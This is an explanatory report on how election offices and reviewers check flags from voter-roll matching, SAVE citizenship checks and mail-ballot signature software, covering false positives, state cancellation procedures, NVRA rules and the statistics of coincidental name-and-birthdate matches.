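# Human Review of Automated Election Fraud Detection: False Positives, Missing Context and Wrongful Accusations

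## What the software flags and why people check it

Election offices use software to look for voters who may not belong on the roll, mail ballots that someone other than the voter may have signed, and vote counts that don't fit the usual pattern. Law enforcement agencies and private groups run similar checks. These checks produce *flags*, which mark a voter, ballot or count as possibly fraudulent or ineligible. A flag is only a lead, and in most systems a *reviewer* (a clerk, a signature checker, an investigator or a judge) examines it before anyone takes action.

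All 49 U.S. states that require voter registration look regularly for voters who have moved, died or otherwise lost eligibility, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026), and 44 states verify by signature, witness or identification number that mail ballots come from the intended voter. Much of the software simply matches database records. Some of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

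### List matching

List matching compares a voter roll with itself or with another database, using names, birth dates, addresses and, where the office holds them, driver's license or Social Security numbers. It produces a list of records that seem to belong to the same person, along with an inference, for example that the voter has died or has registered twice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections* (2026), the usual sources for comparison include motor vehicle agencies, death and felony records, the Postal Service's change-of-address file, other states' rolls, and SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security service that checks immigration and citizenship status.

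One example is the Electronic Registration Information Center, or ERIC, a nonprofit run by its member states. Morse, Orey and Bautista (2025), in *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance*, call it the largest interstate data-sharing program. Members send in their voter rolls and motor vehicle records, and ERIC's staff compare these with each other and with a federal death file. If a voter on one member state's roll gets a driver's license in another, the newer license record puts the voter's name in a report of apparent movers, and officials in the first state must at least contact the voter. In 2026, up to July 31, ERIC sent 22 states and the District of Columbia reports of about 604,000 apparent moves between members, 881,000 apparent moves within a state, 61,000 duplicates and 17,000 deaths.

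ERIC describes its tool as matching software. Padmanabhan, MacCarthaigh and Simoes (2024) suggest in *AI could help cut voter fraud* that the tool may not use sophisticated AI, though they would expect an AI system to apply much the same logic on a larger scale. Machine learning is also used on voter rolls. Caltech's *How Do Election Officials Check for and Prevent Voter-Registration Fraud?* describes algorithms that monitor the rolls of Los Angeles and Orange counties in California daily for errors, large numbers of duplicates and signs of data tampering.

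### Signature comparison

Voters usually sign the envelope when they return a mail ballot, and many election offices compare that signature with older ones on file. Washoe County, Nevada, does the first comparison by machine. According to the county's *Automatic Signature Verification*, a scanner captures the signature, and software scores its similarity to those in the voter's registration record. The signature passes if it reaches a set score; otherwise it goes to election staff, who decide whether to ask the voter to confirm it.

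The passing score for signatures in the November 2026 election was 72. Washoe County's *Observation Questions* (2026), a page of answers to election observers, says this score was chosen because every signature that reached it in testing also passed a manual check. That is decent evidence that the machine will not accept signatures that a person would have rejected. It does not show how many genuine signatures score below 72, and these create work for staff and trouble for voters.

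In Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, signature verification machines typically accept only 20 to 25 percent of mail ballot envelopes, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How many mail ballots make it through the signature verification machine?* Because most signatures there fail the automatic check, a failure gives very little reason for suspicion.

Machine learning is most common in signature software. Parascript, which sells such software to election offices, describes its product in *SignatureXpert.AI* as machine learning-based software that works from one or more reference signatures. The number of references matters because nobody signs the same way twice. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that the FBI had explored using AI to compare signatures on tens of thousands of 2020 mail ballot envelopes, which agents had seized from Fulton County, Georgia. Internal messages suggested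 that the bureau would compare each envelope with a single registration form. Experts told ProPublica that so small a sample would make apparent mismatches much more likely. Banks and certified examiners typically use many signatures.

Private litigants also use the technology. Some Arizona election lawyers now use Signafide, a machine learning program that looks for defects and invalid signatures in candidates' petitions, alongside human reviewers (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Arizona also lets voters show identification instead of having their signatures compared. In November 2026, more than 75,000 people chose this option, about a quarter of those who dropped off mail ballots on Election Day (Hupka, 2026, *Did a new voting option help speed up election results in Arizona?*).

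### Statistical tests of vote counts

In the third family, often called election forensics, an analyst compares each precinct's reported vote or turnout totals with an expected pattern, such as turnout in similar places or earlier years. The output is a list of precincts that do not fit the pattern. The list doesn't identify individual voters or ballots, and it isn't enough on its own to distinguish a stuffed ballot box from a typing mistake.

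The Caltech/MIT Voting Technology Project ran a test of this kind on Orange County's turnout in 2018. A small number of results departed from expectation. Caltech reports that researchers investigated them and found that every one was a reporting or administrative error. The test was still useful because a county wants to find such errors. But an observer who had published the list of odd precincts as evidence of fraud would have been wrong about all of them. Such comparisons don't require machine learning, although an analyst can use a trained model to set the expected pattern.

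### The case for automating the first screen

The main argument for using software is the volume of records. The US Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* (2026), a summary of the commission's national survey, reports 211 million active registered voters in November 2024. Election offices received 103.5 million registration transactions between the 2022 and 2024 registration deadlines, or roughly 140,000 a day.

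Those figures cover 6,461 jurisdictions, and a clerk with two thousand voters could perhaps keep up by hand, but a statewide roll is too large for that. Sweeney and Visnaw found in *Measuring Mistakes* that Ohio's roll averaged about 8.1 million records between June and November 2024. Checking a list of *n* records for duplicates by comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 33 trillion for Ohio. A clerk would avoid most of these by sorting the records by name and birth date first, but sorting eight million records still requires a computer.

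Rolls also go out of date quickly, and voters do little to correct them. Morse and colleagues note that about 28.2 million Americans, or 8.7 percent of the population, moved in 2022. Yet voters' own requests accounted for only 2.6 percent of removals between 2022 and 2024. In a 2008 survey, one voter in four wrongly believed that registrations update automatically when voters move. Officials cannot rely on the post office either, since fewer than a quarter of the voters whom Orange County identified as having left had filed a change of address. Comparing the roll with driver's license records catches many of the moves that voters never report.

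Mail ballots pose a similar problem, with a deadline. Voters returned about 48 million of them in 2024. Each of Clark County's two machines can process about 18,000 signatures an hour. Fifty people, each taking ten seconds per signature, would have to work without a break to match one machine. Washoe County also says that software applies the same standard to every envelope in the first round, which tired staff may not do.

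Padmanabhan and his co-authors object that this sort of automation is lopsided. Software is good at finding something odd in existing data and bad at noticing people who are missing from it, so it will produce more demands that voters prove they still live somewhere than invitations to new residents to register. There is something to this, but the imbalance partly reflects which comparison an office chooses to run. ERIC also searches motor vehicle records for people who are absent from the rolls, and in 2024 it identified over 1.2 million who might be eligible to register. (People with neither a license nor a state identification card remain invisible to it.)

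These arguments show that people need software to search millions of records, but not how far to trust the results or whether software should make the final decision.

### How a flag can be wrong

A *false positive* is a flag on a legitimate voter, ballot or count. A *false negative* is a real problem that the software misses. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct. If an office receives 100 flags and 60 are correct, precision is 60 percent. The *base rate* is the share of all voters, ballots or counts that are ineligible or fraudulent, whether or not the software flags them.

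A small trial in North Carolina illustrates most of these terms. During the 2024 primary, ten counties tested signature software, and in Rowan County it reviewed 308 absentee ballots and flagged 24 as possible mismatches. Staff examined the flagged signatures by hand and were satisfied with them, Carolina Public Press reported. If the staff were right, all 24 flags were false positives and precision was zero. But 308 ballots from one county's primary may well have included no bad signatures, and with a base rate of zero, every flag is a false positive, however good the software is.

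False negatives are harder to find because no one has a reason to recheck a signature the software accepted. Reuters' *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software in mail-in surge*, from September 2020, describes one in Oregon, where the software accepted the word "deceased" as a match for the signature of a voter named Denise. Only one of the officials Reuters interviewed could identify an error of any kind. Such errors may be rare, or most of them may never be discovered.

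The problems this software looks for tend to be very rare. Votebeat reported that one county official ran her voter roll through SAVE, checked the initial flags against other databases, and found 30 noncitizens, about 0.01 percent of the county's voters. When one voter in ten thousand is ineligible, even a small error rate among the other 9,999 can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

False positives also have different causes, and the cause determines what a reviewer needs to catch them. Some are *data errors*, in which a record is wrong or the software has treated two people's records as one person's. The now-defunct Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck Program looked for people registered in more than one state by matching first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it produced 100,140 matches between Iowa and other participating states. Morse and colleagues, drawing on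 an earlier study, report that both records included the last four digits of a Social Security number in only about 34,900 of those pairs. The digits differed in 8,913 of these 34,900 pairs, about a quarter. Typing mistakes could explain a few of the differences, but most of those pairs were presumably two different people who shared a name and date of birth.

A *contextual error* can occur even when every record is accurate. For example, a permanent resident gets a driver's license in 2019, and the motor vehicle agency correctly records her as a noncitizen. She naturalizes in 2022 and registers to vote. In 2026 the state compares its voter roll with the license file. The software correctly links her two records but flags her as a noncitizen, because her naturalization is in neither database. Morse and colleagues write that news of a naturalization often reaches other agencies late or not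 at all, so citizenship audits routinely flag naturalized voters.

Better identifiers help with data errors. Colorado joined its motor vehicle data to its voter roll and now has a full or partial Social Security number for 99.4 percent of voter records, compared with 66 percent in Wyoming, so it can distinguish people with the same name far more easily. Better identifiers don't help a naturalized voter, because they would only make officials more confident that the old noncitizen record belongs to her. To catch the mistake, a reviewer needs a *second source*, a record independent of the one that produced the flag, such as a naturalization certificate.

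Both kinds of error can appear in the same batch of flags. Sweeney and Visnaw describe interviews with Wisconsin voters whom government records wrongly showed as having moved. Some registrations had an apartment number or a spelling that did not match the driver's license, which are data errors a careful clerk might spot on the screen. In other cases, a college student had a campus address on one record but regarded the family home as the permanent one. Both addresses were real, and a clerk could not have told from the records which one the student meant to vote from. Reviewers comparing signatures face the same difficulty when a voter has had a stroke or signed in a hurry.

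### The two harms

Reviewers have to avoid both stopping an eligible voter and missing a real offence. An ineligible person who stays on the roll may cast a vote that should not count, and someone registered in two places may vote twice. An eligible person who is removed may lose their vote. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of frequent list maintenance point to double voting and impersonation, while opponents of some practices object that the removals may break federal or state law.

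The two harms need not be similar in size. Kansas is the starkest example in Morse and colleagues' report, although it involved a paperwork requirement rather than detection software. A federal court found 39 confirmed cases of noncitizens registering in the state between 1999 and 2013. Kansas began requiring documentary proof of citizenship in 2013, and the rule blocked about 31,000 applicants in roughly two years, more than 99 percent of them citizens. A state is entitled to want to prevent cases like those 39, but it has to decide how many citizens it can justify blocking to do so.

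With software, setting the threshold is part of that choice. A higher passing score for signatures lets fewer forgeries through but sends more genuine voters' signatures to manual review, and a lower score does the reverse. An FBI technology specialist made a similar point to ProPublica about the Fulton County proposal: "It's up to the builder of the system to define the guidelines." Human review eases the trade-off because an office can set a strict threshold and have people clear the legitimate ballots it flags, but only if the reviewers have the time and information to do so.

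Even then, some cases are never resolved. In Washoe County's June 2026 primary, 1,614 mail ballots needed a signature cure, in which the voter supplies a missing signature or confirms a doubtful one. Washoe County (2026) reported that 938 voters did so and had their ballots counted. The other 676 ballots were not counted. Some may have been forgeries, and some probably came from eligible voters who never saw the letter or did not get round to answering it, but the county's total does not separate them.

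## What laws and manuals require reviewers to do

In the United States, what a reviewer must do with a flag depends on the type of flag and often on the state. Federal law sets out a detailed procedure for voters who seem to have moved, but says very little about voters who seem to be noncitizens. States cover those cases in their own statutes and manuals, and a state that uses SAVE must also follow its agreement with the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). State law almost entirely governs signature checks on mail ballots.

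### Suspected movers

The main federal law is the National Voter Registration Act of 1993, or NVRA. According to *Voter Registration* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, six states are exempt because they either have no voter registration (North Dakota) or have long let people register on Election Day (the other five). Under the act, codified in *Title 52* of the U.S. Code, a state may remove voters from the roll at their request, because they died or moved, or because state law disqualifies them for a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. It may not remove anyone just for failing to vote, and it must treat voters uniformly.

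A registrar cannot remove a voter solely because the Postal Service's file shows that she has left the county. If she confirms the move in writing, the registrar can remove her. Otherwise the registrar mails her a forwardable notice with a prepaid return card, then waits through two federal general elections. If the notice goes out in March 2026 and she neither returns the card nor votes, the registrar can remove her only after the November 2028 election. Until then she can vote, though a poll worker may first ask her to affirm her address. A false positive of this kind places very little burden on an eligible voter, even if she throws the letter away.

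Suspected noncitizens do not get this waiting period. The act does not list noncitizenship as a ground for removal, and states that remove noncitizens generally reason that the list protects only people who were eligible in the first place. Morse and colleagues write that policymakers have given little thought to procedural protections for voters flagged as noncitizens, and recommend letting these voters affirm their citizenship before removal. States have some reason to move faster, because noncitizens who vote risk fines, jail or deportation, according to Putterman (2026), in *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?* But a faster process also gives citizens less time to notice and correct a mistake.

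### Duties that come with SAVE

U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS agency that runs SAVE, requires election offices to sign an agreement before using it. USCIS's early 2026 *Memorandum of Agreement* with North Carolina follows a template last revised in June 2025, so other states have probably accepted much the same terms.

The election office submits a voter's name, date of birth and at least one identifying number to SAVE. If SAVE returns anything other than "U.S. citizen", the office must request additional verification, which may require documents from the voter. It cannot act against the voter while a required check is unfinished. If SAVE still does not confirm citizenship, the office must notify the voter and allow a "meaningful opportunity to respond" before it refuses or cancels a registration. It must also let the voter use its normal appeal process and, if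 necessary, contact USCIS to correct the immigration record before a final decision. Staff must complete training before using SAVE, and the state must hold its county officials to the same terms.

USCIS makes no recommendation about any voter, and the agreement leaves eligibility decisions to the election office. A DHS privacy notice (2025) describes the same division of responsibility and adds that the SAVE program may not always know what the other agency decided. If a county clears a voter and nobody tells USCIS, the wrong record may stay in place for the next search. Texas tries to prevent this by requiring counties to send the state a copy of any proof of citizenship they receive, so the state can pass it on to USCIS (Texas Secretary of State, *List Maintenance Activity Involving Potential Non-United States Citizens*, 2025).

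According to a footnote in the agreement, people who became citizens as children through a parent's naturalization may have no citizenship record in SAVE unless they later applied for a certificate. If SAVE fails to verify someone who arrived as a child, the reviewer therefore has only weak evidence that the person is not a citizen.

Voters cannot enforce these duties because the agreement gives no rights to third parties. USCIS can audit an office and suspend its access, but voters have to rely on other laws, such as the NVRA. It allows private lawsuits, but normally only after the voter has sent the state's chief election official a written complaint and given the state 90 days to correct the violation. The wait falls to 20 days if the violation occurs within 120 days before a federal election, and voters can skip the complaint if it occurs within 30 days before the election.

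### From flag to cancellation in Texas

Texas has published unusually detailed steps for reviewing citizenship flags, partly because of a 2019 lawsuit over the state's search for noncitizens. The settlement produced the procedure that Ingram (2021), then the state's director of elections, sent to county registrars in *Election Advisory No. 2021-11*.

In Texas, the state flags voters using records from its driver's license agency, the Department of Public Safety, of people who showed evidence of noncitizenship when they last obtained or renewed a license or identification card. The Secretary of State's office matches these records to the voter roll by first and last name plus either a full Social Security number, a license or card number, or the last four Social Security digits and a date of birth. It then keeps only voters who registered before the license was issued or within 29 days afterwards.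 This date filter prevents many errors caused by missing context. It would exclude the naturalized voter in the earlier example before her name reached a Texas reviewer, because she registered long after getting her license.

County registrars must treat all the remaining records as "weak matches", no matter how many digits agree, and cannot cancel a registration based on a weak match alone. This is sensible, because even when a record matches perfectly, the person may have become a citizen later.

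The registrar next pulls the voter's application file and looks for earlier proof of citizenship. Other local agencies may have verified the voter's status, and some registrars keep lists of naturalized citizens or can recognize forms that voters filled in at a naturalization ceremony. If any of these sources confirms eligibility, the registrar should not send a letter. State law lets registrars use "any lawful means" to investigate but doesn't set a minimum number of sources. When the state sent out its SAVE flags in 2025, the Texas Secretary of State encouraged counties to carry out "rigorous investigations."

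The legal test for sending a notice is "reason to believe" that the voter is no longer eligible. Under the advisory's interpretation, being on the list meets that test unless the county's own investigation shows that the voter is a citizen. A registrar who investigates and finds no evidence of citizenship can therefore send the notice. The voter then has 30 days to supply a passport, birth certificate, naturalization certificate or other accepted proof, in person or by mail, fax or email.

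If the voter replies, the registrar decides whether the evidence is good enough. If the voter doesn't reply within 30 days, or the letter comes back as undeliverable with no forwarding address, the registrar must cancel the registration. The registrar does this on the basis of a database record, and no official has to establish that the voter is a noncitizen. A voter who later produces proof of citizenship, even at the polling place, gets the registration back immediately.

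In October 2025 Texas began using SAVE as the source of its flags. The Texas Secretary of State (2025) told counties that the process would be largely the same, but the state did not first compare the new flags with its own driver's license records. The Texas Tribune reports that the state asked the license agency to make that comparison in May 2026, months after counties had begun mailing notices. The agency's records contained proof of citizenship for some of the flagged voters, and the state told counties to reinstate any of them whose registrations had been canceled, without waiting to hear from the voters. If the state had checked those records before sending out the list, those voters need not have received notices.

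### When the voter does not answer

The *default outcome* is what happens to a flagged voter who does not answer a notice. For citizenship flags in 2026, it depended heavily on the state.

| State | Steps before cancellation | Default outcome | Can the voter vote in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | County investigation and a 30-day notice | Cancellation | Yes, during the 30 days; after cancellation, only with proof of citizenship |
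| Kansas | Notice, and a "challenged" or "pending" mark on the record | The mark stays until the county resolves the case | Yes, but officials set the ballot aside and may not count it |
| North Carolina | A formal challenge and a hearing | No automatic cancellation | The state's letter does not itself prevent it |
| Ohio | Notice and a chance to prove citizenship under the state manual; "prompt" cancellation under the statute | Cancellation | After cancellation, by provisional ballot, which officials hold until they confirm eligibility |

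Anthony Nel's case shows how much the choice of default can matter. *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program* (Hanna, 2026) reports that Nel, who became a citizen at 16 when his parents naturalized, got a notice in Texas that looked to him like junk mail. He missed the 30-day deadline because he was waiting for a new passport, and his county temporarily canceled his registration. In North Carolina, he would not have lost his registration because of the delay alone. In Kansas, he could have voted while he waited, though his ballot might not have counted.

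Kansas adopted its rule in April 2026, when lawmakers overrode the governor's veto. A voter's protection there depends partly on which database flagged them. Under the Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2437* (2026), the secretary of state compares the voter roll with SAVE twice a year and sends the names of possible noncitizens to the counties, which remove anyone "confirmed to be ineligible". The law doesn't define confirmation or set a deadline for it. A separate provision covers lists of noncitizens' driver's licenses. After the secretary of state investigates, counties remove names within five business days and then tell the voters that proof of citizenship will get them reinstated.

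The Kansas law also requires an annual report of how many voters were checked, flagged and removed, but not of how many flagged voters turned out to be citizens. Legislators therefore cannot work out what share of the flags were correct, because the flagged voters who stay on the roll will include both people who proved their citizenship and people whose cases are still pending.

North Carolina has the gentlest default of the four. In October 2026, about three weeks before the election, the state board began writing to 1,392 voters whom SAVE had flagged. It asked them to provide information on their citizenship or request removal, and described both as voluntary. The board said that the letter did not cancel any registrations and that any challenge would have to follow the usual procedure. But Knutson and Rice (2026), in *North Carolina sends vague letter to voters flagged by citizenship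 database*, point out that the letter left unclear whether someone who did not reply could vote. It may have led some citizens not to vote.

Ohio is the most confusing case because its statute and its manual seem to differ. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Review of database for noncitizens* (2026), the secretary of state must check the roll against SAVE and driver's license records at least monthly and report apparent noncitizens to county boards. The boards "promptly shall cancel" those registrations. Wendel's summary of the bill for the legislature also described prompt cancellation as a requirement. Two groups sued, arguing among other things that the law allowed removals without prior notice.

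The Ohio Attorney General's *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) replied that the state's election manual still applied. Under the manual, the secretary of state writes to "confirmed" noncitizens first and orders a removal only if they fail to prove citizenship. The Ohio Secretary of State's *Directive 2026-02* (2026) instructs boards to follow the manual, so a flagged Ohioan should get a letter before losing the registration. But the secretary writes the manual, and a later secretary could change it. The statute gives voters weaker protection than the manual. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Occurrences resulting in cancellation of registration* (2026), the board sends written notice of the cancellation and the reason for it, and must restore a registration canceled by mistake as though the cancellation had never happened. The voter can also ask for a hearing and an administrative appeal.

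The same Ohio law requires the secretary to refer every person on the noncitizen report to the state's election integrity unit for further investigation. A database error can therefore lead to a citizen being investigated as well as removed from the roll. By contrast, when one person formally challenges another's registration, the board must set a hearing within ten days and give the challenged voter at least three days' notice, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that advocates for voting rights.

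Ohio also requires the board to mark a voter as needing a provisional ballot if the voter's license number, Social Security digits or date of birth does not match government records. The pollbook includes a code for the reason, so a poll worker can explain what needs fixing. A voter who doesn't supply the missing information on Election Day has four more days to do so. After that, the board rejects the ballot and cancels the registration, even if the mismatch came from a clerk's typing mistake.

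Florida's rules are closer to those of Texas. Putterman reports that Florida officials must mail a flagged voter a notice within seven days and remove the voter from the rolls if they do not respond within 30 days, but the voter can request a formal hearing.

### The 90 days before a federal election

The NVRA also requires states to complete any program to "systematically remove" ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. Within those 90 days, states may still remove voters because of death, criminal conviction, mental incapacity or the voter's own request, and officials may still correct records. Outside that period, states have broad discretion over how they maintain their rolls, according to Protect Democracy's *Voter rolls, explained*. The deadline is useful mainly because a citizen removed in October may not have time to get back on the roll.

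The act does not define "systematically". The leading interpretation comes from *Arcia v. Florida Secretary of State*, a 2014 federal appeals decision by Judge Martin about Florida's 2012 search for noncitizens. The court treated mass database matching followed by mailed notices as systematic. It also said that a state could remove a noncitizen at any time based on individual information. If a registrar receives a court record in which a particular voter admits to being a noncitizen, and then investigates that voter, the removal is individual. If software flags 2,000 voters and the office sends them all the same letter, removing those who don't reply is systematic. A case in which software produces the list but a clerk then properly investigates each name is harder to classify.

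The ban's wording supports the view that it covers all systematic removals, not only those of people who have moved. It refers to "ineligible voters" generally, and Congress would not have needed to exempt deaths and convictions if the ban applied only to movers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejects this view. It notes that the preceding paragraph of the act deals entirely with people who have moved, which might suggest that the ban does too. The question is not fully settled, because the Supreme Court, without giving reasons, allowed Virginia to continue a disputed removal program during the 90 days before the 2024 election.

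Under the Texas Secretary of State's *Voter Registration List Maintenance* (2026), the 90-day ban began on August 5, and a registrar who received a sworn challenge to a voter's citizenship after that date had to wait until after the election to hold a hearing. But a registrar who had already mailed a citizenship notice could cancel the registration when the 30 days ran out, even inside the 90-day period. A notice mailed on August 4 could lead to a cancellation in early September, which is hard to reconcile with a law that requires states to complete their programs 90 days before an election. The instructions also delayed challenges to individual voters while allowing removals based on a batch of database flags to go ahead.

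### Who may reject a signature

Rules for mail ballot signatures often make rejection harder than acceptance. In Colorado, one election judge (a trained election worker) or a verification machine can accept a signature. If the judge thinks it doesn't match, or the machine cannot match it, two other judges from different parties compare the signatures together. The clerk treats the ballot as defective only if both agree that the signatures don't match. The clerk then writes to the voter, who has until eight days after the election to fix this by confirming that they returned the ballot and sending a copy of an identification document.

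California presumes that the signature is the voter's and does not require an exact match. Software can accept a signature, but a person must look at any signature it does not accept. Under a 2021 law, officials can reject a signature only if two of them find, beyond a reasonable doubt, that it differs in "multiple, significant, and obvious respects" from every signature in the voter's registration record. The voter then gets a notice and a chance to fix the problem. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for a criminal conviction and is far more demanding than the "reason to believe" that triggers a citizenship notice in Texas.

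Extra reviewers reduce false positives, but probably by less than they would if their mistakes were independent. If each Colorado judge wrongly rejected one genuine signature in ten, three independent judges would all reject the same genuine signature only once in a thousand. But the judges compare the same two signatures, so if a voter's handwriting has changed since a stroke, whatever misled the first judge will probably mislead the other two. The cure process adds new information because the voter can explain the difference, but only if the voter gets the letter and answers it. A Colorado voter who does not answer may face more than a lost vote, since state law has long required clerks to send unresolved signatures to the district attorney.

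### Whether rules on AI apply

Rules written specifically for AI add little to these protections. The federal cybersecurity agency's 2024 guidance to election offices on generative AI covers threats such as faked recordings and phishing, not list matching or signature software. The duties in the SAVE agreement and state law apply to a result whether or not machine learning produced it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight in detail. It requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But the act's definition of AI excludes most list matching, because it leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Machine learning signature software may count as AI but not as high-risk, because the act's elections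 category covers systems intended to influence a result or how people vote, and its biometric category leaves out tools that only verify a person's claimed identity. A European police force that used AI to assess the reliability of evidence in a fraud investigation would probably fall under Article 14, but an election office using similar software to check envelopes probably would not.

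## How often matches are wrong: probability and data studies

How much checking a flag needs depends on how likely it is to be wrong. Estimates of that likelihood come partly from simple arithmetic and partly from a few studies in which researchers obtained voter files and found an independent way to check which matches were right for at least some of the records.

### Precision when the problem is rare

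Precision depends on the base rate, *b*, the software's detection rate, *d*, and its false positive rate, *f*. The detection rate is the share of ineligible voters that the software flags, and the false positive rate is the share of eligible voters that it flags.

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The numerator is the share of the whole roll that the software flags correctly, and the denominator is the share it flags, correctly or not.

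Suppose a state has 10 million registered voters and 1,000 of them are ineligible. That base rate, 0.01 percent, is about what the county official mentioned earlier found when she checked her roll for noncitizens. Suppose also that the software catches 90 percent of the ineligible voters and wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of the 9,999,000 eligible ones. It then produces 900 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision is 47 percent, so slightly more than half of the voters it flags are eligible.

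If only 100 voters were ineligible, the same software would produce 90 correct flags and still about 1,000 wrong ones, so precision would fall to 8 percent. With 10,000 ineligible voters, precision would be 90 percent. A vendor's accuracy figures are therefore of little use to an election office until it has some idea of the base rate. As a rough rule, when the problem is rare, most flags will be wrong if *f* is larger than *b* times *d*.

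If a reviewer then clears 95 percent of the wrong flags and mistakenly clears 5 percent of the correct ones, about 855 correct flags and 50 wrong flags on eligible voters remain. Precision rises from 47 to 94 percent, but the reviewer has to examine 1,900 cases. The state also misses 145 ineligible voters: 100 whom the software never flagged and 45 whom the reviewer cleared.

### Checking a flag against the same record

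The reviewer in this example is useful because some of the evidence differs between eligible and ineligible voters. Before the review, the odds that a flag is correct are 900 to 1,000, or 0.9 to 1. The reviewer upholds 95 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the wrong ones, so a correct flag is 19 times as likely to survive as a wrong one. Multiplying 0.9 by 19 gives odds of about 17 to 1 after the review, or 855 correct flags to 50 wrong ones.

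Suppose instead that the 1,000 wrongly flagged voters are naturalized citizens whose driver's license records still list them as noncitizens. The reviewer checks each flag against the license file. The files list all 900 ineligible voters and all 1,000 citizens as noncitizens, so the reviewer upholds every flag. Because correct and wrong flags are equally likely to survive, the review multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by 1, and precision stays at 47 percent. A second reviewer with the same file would not help. The review might even do harm, because the office can now say that a person checked every case.

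Some wrong flags come from data errors that a careful reviewer can spot. If 400 of the 1,000 were of this kind and the reviewer cleared them all, precision would rise to 60 percent. Spending more time on the same file would not raise it further.

Chaudhary (2026), in *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale*, measured how quickly this kind of problem can build up in a different type of voter data, records of whom voters live with. The study followed North Carolina registrants by their permanent voter numbers through 40 snapshots of the roll between 2008 and 2026. Eight years after a simulated vendor built its file from the 2016 roll, the file still contained the addresses of 83 percent of the voters who remained registered. The household listed at the address was exactly right for only 32 percent of those voters, compared with 76 to 86 percent, depending on the date, when the file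 was ten months old.

Among the voters whom the study's matching program linked, replacing its links with perfect ones changed the share of correct households by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Rebuilding the file every year improved accuracy far more than any stricter matching threshold did. These percentages don't apply to noncitizen searches, because households change more often than citizenship. Still, an office that wants fewer contextual errors should probably spend on fresher records before a better matcher.

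### Coincidences of name and birth date

Many searches treat two records with the same name and date of birth as one person. This can wrongly match different people because of a version of the birthday problem, which *Birthday Paradox on steroids*, a Delft University blog post, applies to claims of double voting. In a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is more than 50 percent, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair could match.

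Voter rolls include the year of birth, which makes any two people much less likely to match, but they also contain far more people. A group of 1,000 voters who share a first and last name contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, there are about 21,915 possible dates, so the expected number of pairs in which two different people share both a name and a birth date is 499,500 / 21,915, or about 23.

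The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of people. A hundred voters with the same name would probably produce no chance match, while 10,000 would produce about 2,280. A clerk who has worked for years with one county's roll may never have seen two strangers with the same name and birth date, and could reasonably doubt that a national search turns up huge numbers of them.

Real birth dates are unevenly spread, which makes it more common for two voters to share a name and birth date by coincidence. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) found in *One Person, One Vote* that American voters' birthdays are more frequent in autumn and on weekdays. Women named June tend to be born in June, and many named Josefina were born on March 19, the name's feast day. Names also go in and out of fashion, so two people with the same first name are more likely than other pairs to be close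 in age.

*Seeing Double Voting* (McDonald and Levitt, 2008) was an early attempt to account for coincidental matches between vote records. The Brennan Center, where Levitt had worked as a lawyer, had criticized a report on illegitimate votes in New Jersey for assuming that two records with the same name and birth date belonged to one person. McDonald and Levitt found 884 such pairs in New Jersey's records for the 2004 presidential election. They then simulated how many matches chance would produce, drawing each voter's birth year from the actual age distribution and the birthday at random. Their 95 percent confidence interval for the number of people who had voted twice was 300 to 500, so chance accounted for very roughly half of the pairs.

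That estimate was almost certainly still too high. The simulation used the same age distribution for every name, even though names go in and out of fashion, and it made no allowance for errors in the state's records of who voted. When Goel and colleagues applied the same method to national data, they got about 200,000 double votes, around ten times their own estimate.

### Double voting in the 2012 election

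Goel and colleagues studied how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. They used a national voter file from TargetSmart, a commercial data vendor, with 126 million records of votes cast. Public voter files don't include Social Security numbers, so the researchers could not tell whether a particular pair of records belonged to one person. Instead, they estimated the total by counting the matching pairs and subtracting the number expected by chance.

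They did this separately for each combination of first name, last name and birth year. Let *n* be the number of vote records in the group, *m* the number of pairs with the same birthday, and *s* the probability that two different people in the group share a birthday. The estimated number of double voters is

(*m* − *s* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2) / (1 − *s*)

Dividing by 1 − *s* makes a small correction for the double voters' own records being among the pairs. For example, 200 vote records with the same name and a 1970 birth year form 19,900 pairs. If birthdays were evenly spread, about 54.5 of those pairs would match by chance. If the file had 57 matches, the estimate would be two or three double voters, but nobody could tell which of the 57 pairs were theirs.

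The researchers first dropped vote records with a birthday on the first of the month. About 14 percent of records had one, when about 3 percent should have, because some officials enter that date when they don't know the real one. The researchers also dropped seven states whose files seemed to give many fathers and sons the same birth date. The remaining 104 million records contained 763,133 matching pairs, of which an estimated 21,724 were double votes. By that estimate, if someone had published the pairs as a list of double voters, about 97 percent of the list would have been wrong. Scaled up to the whole electorate, the estimate was 33,346 double voters, or about one voter in 4,000.

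Even this may be too high, because election workers sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. A North Carolina state representative seemed to have voted in both Carolinas in 2004 because his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book on the line for his old registration instead of her own. To see how common such mistakes might be, the researchers compared Philadelphia's poll books from 2010 with its electronic records, covering about 29,000 registrations in 47 precincts. About 1 percent of the registrations with no vote recorded in the poll books had one in the electronic records.

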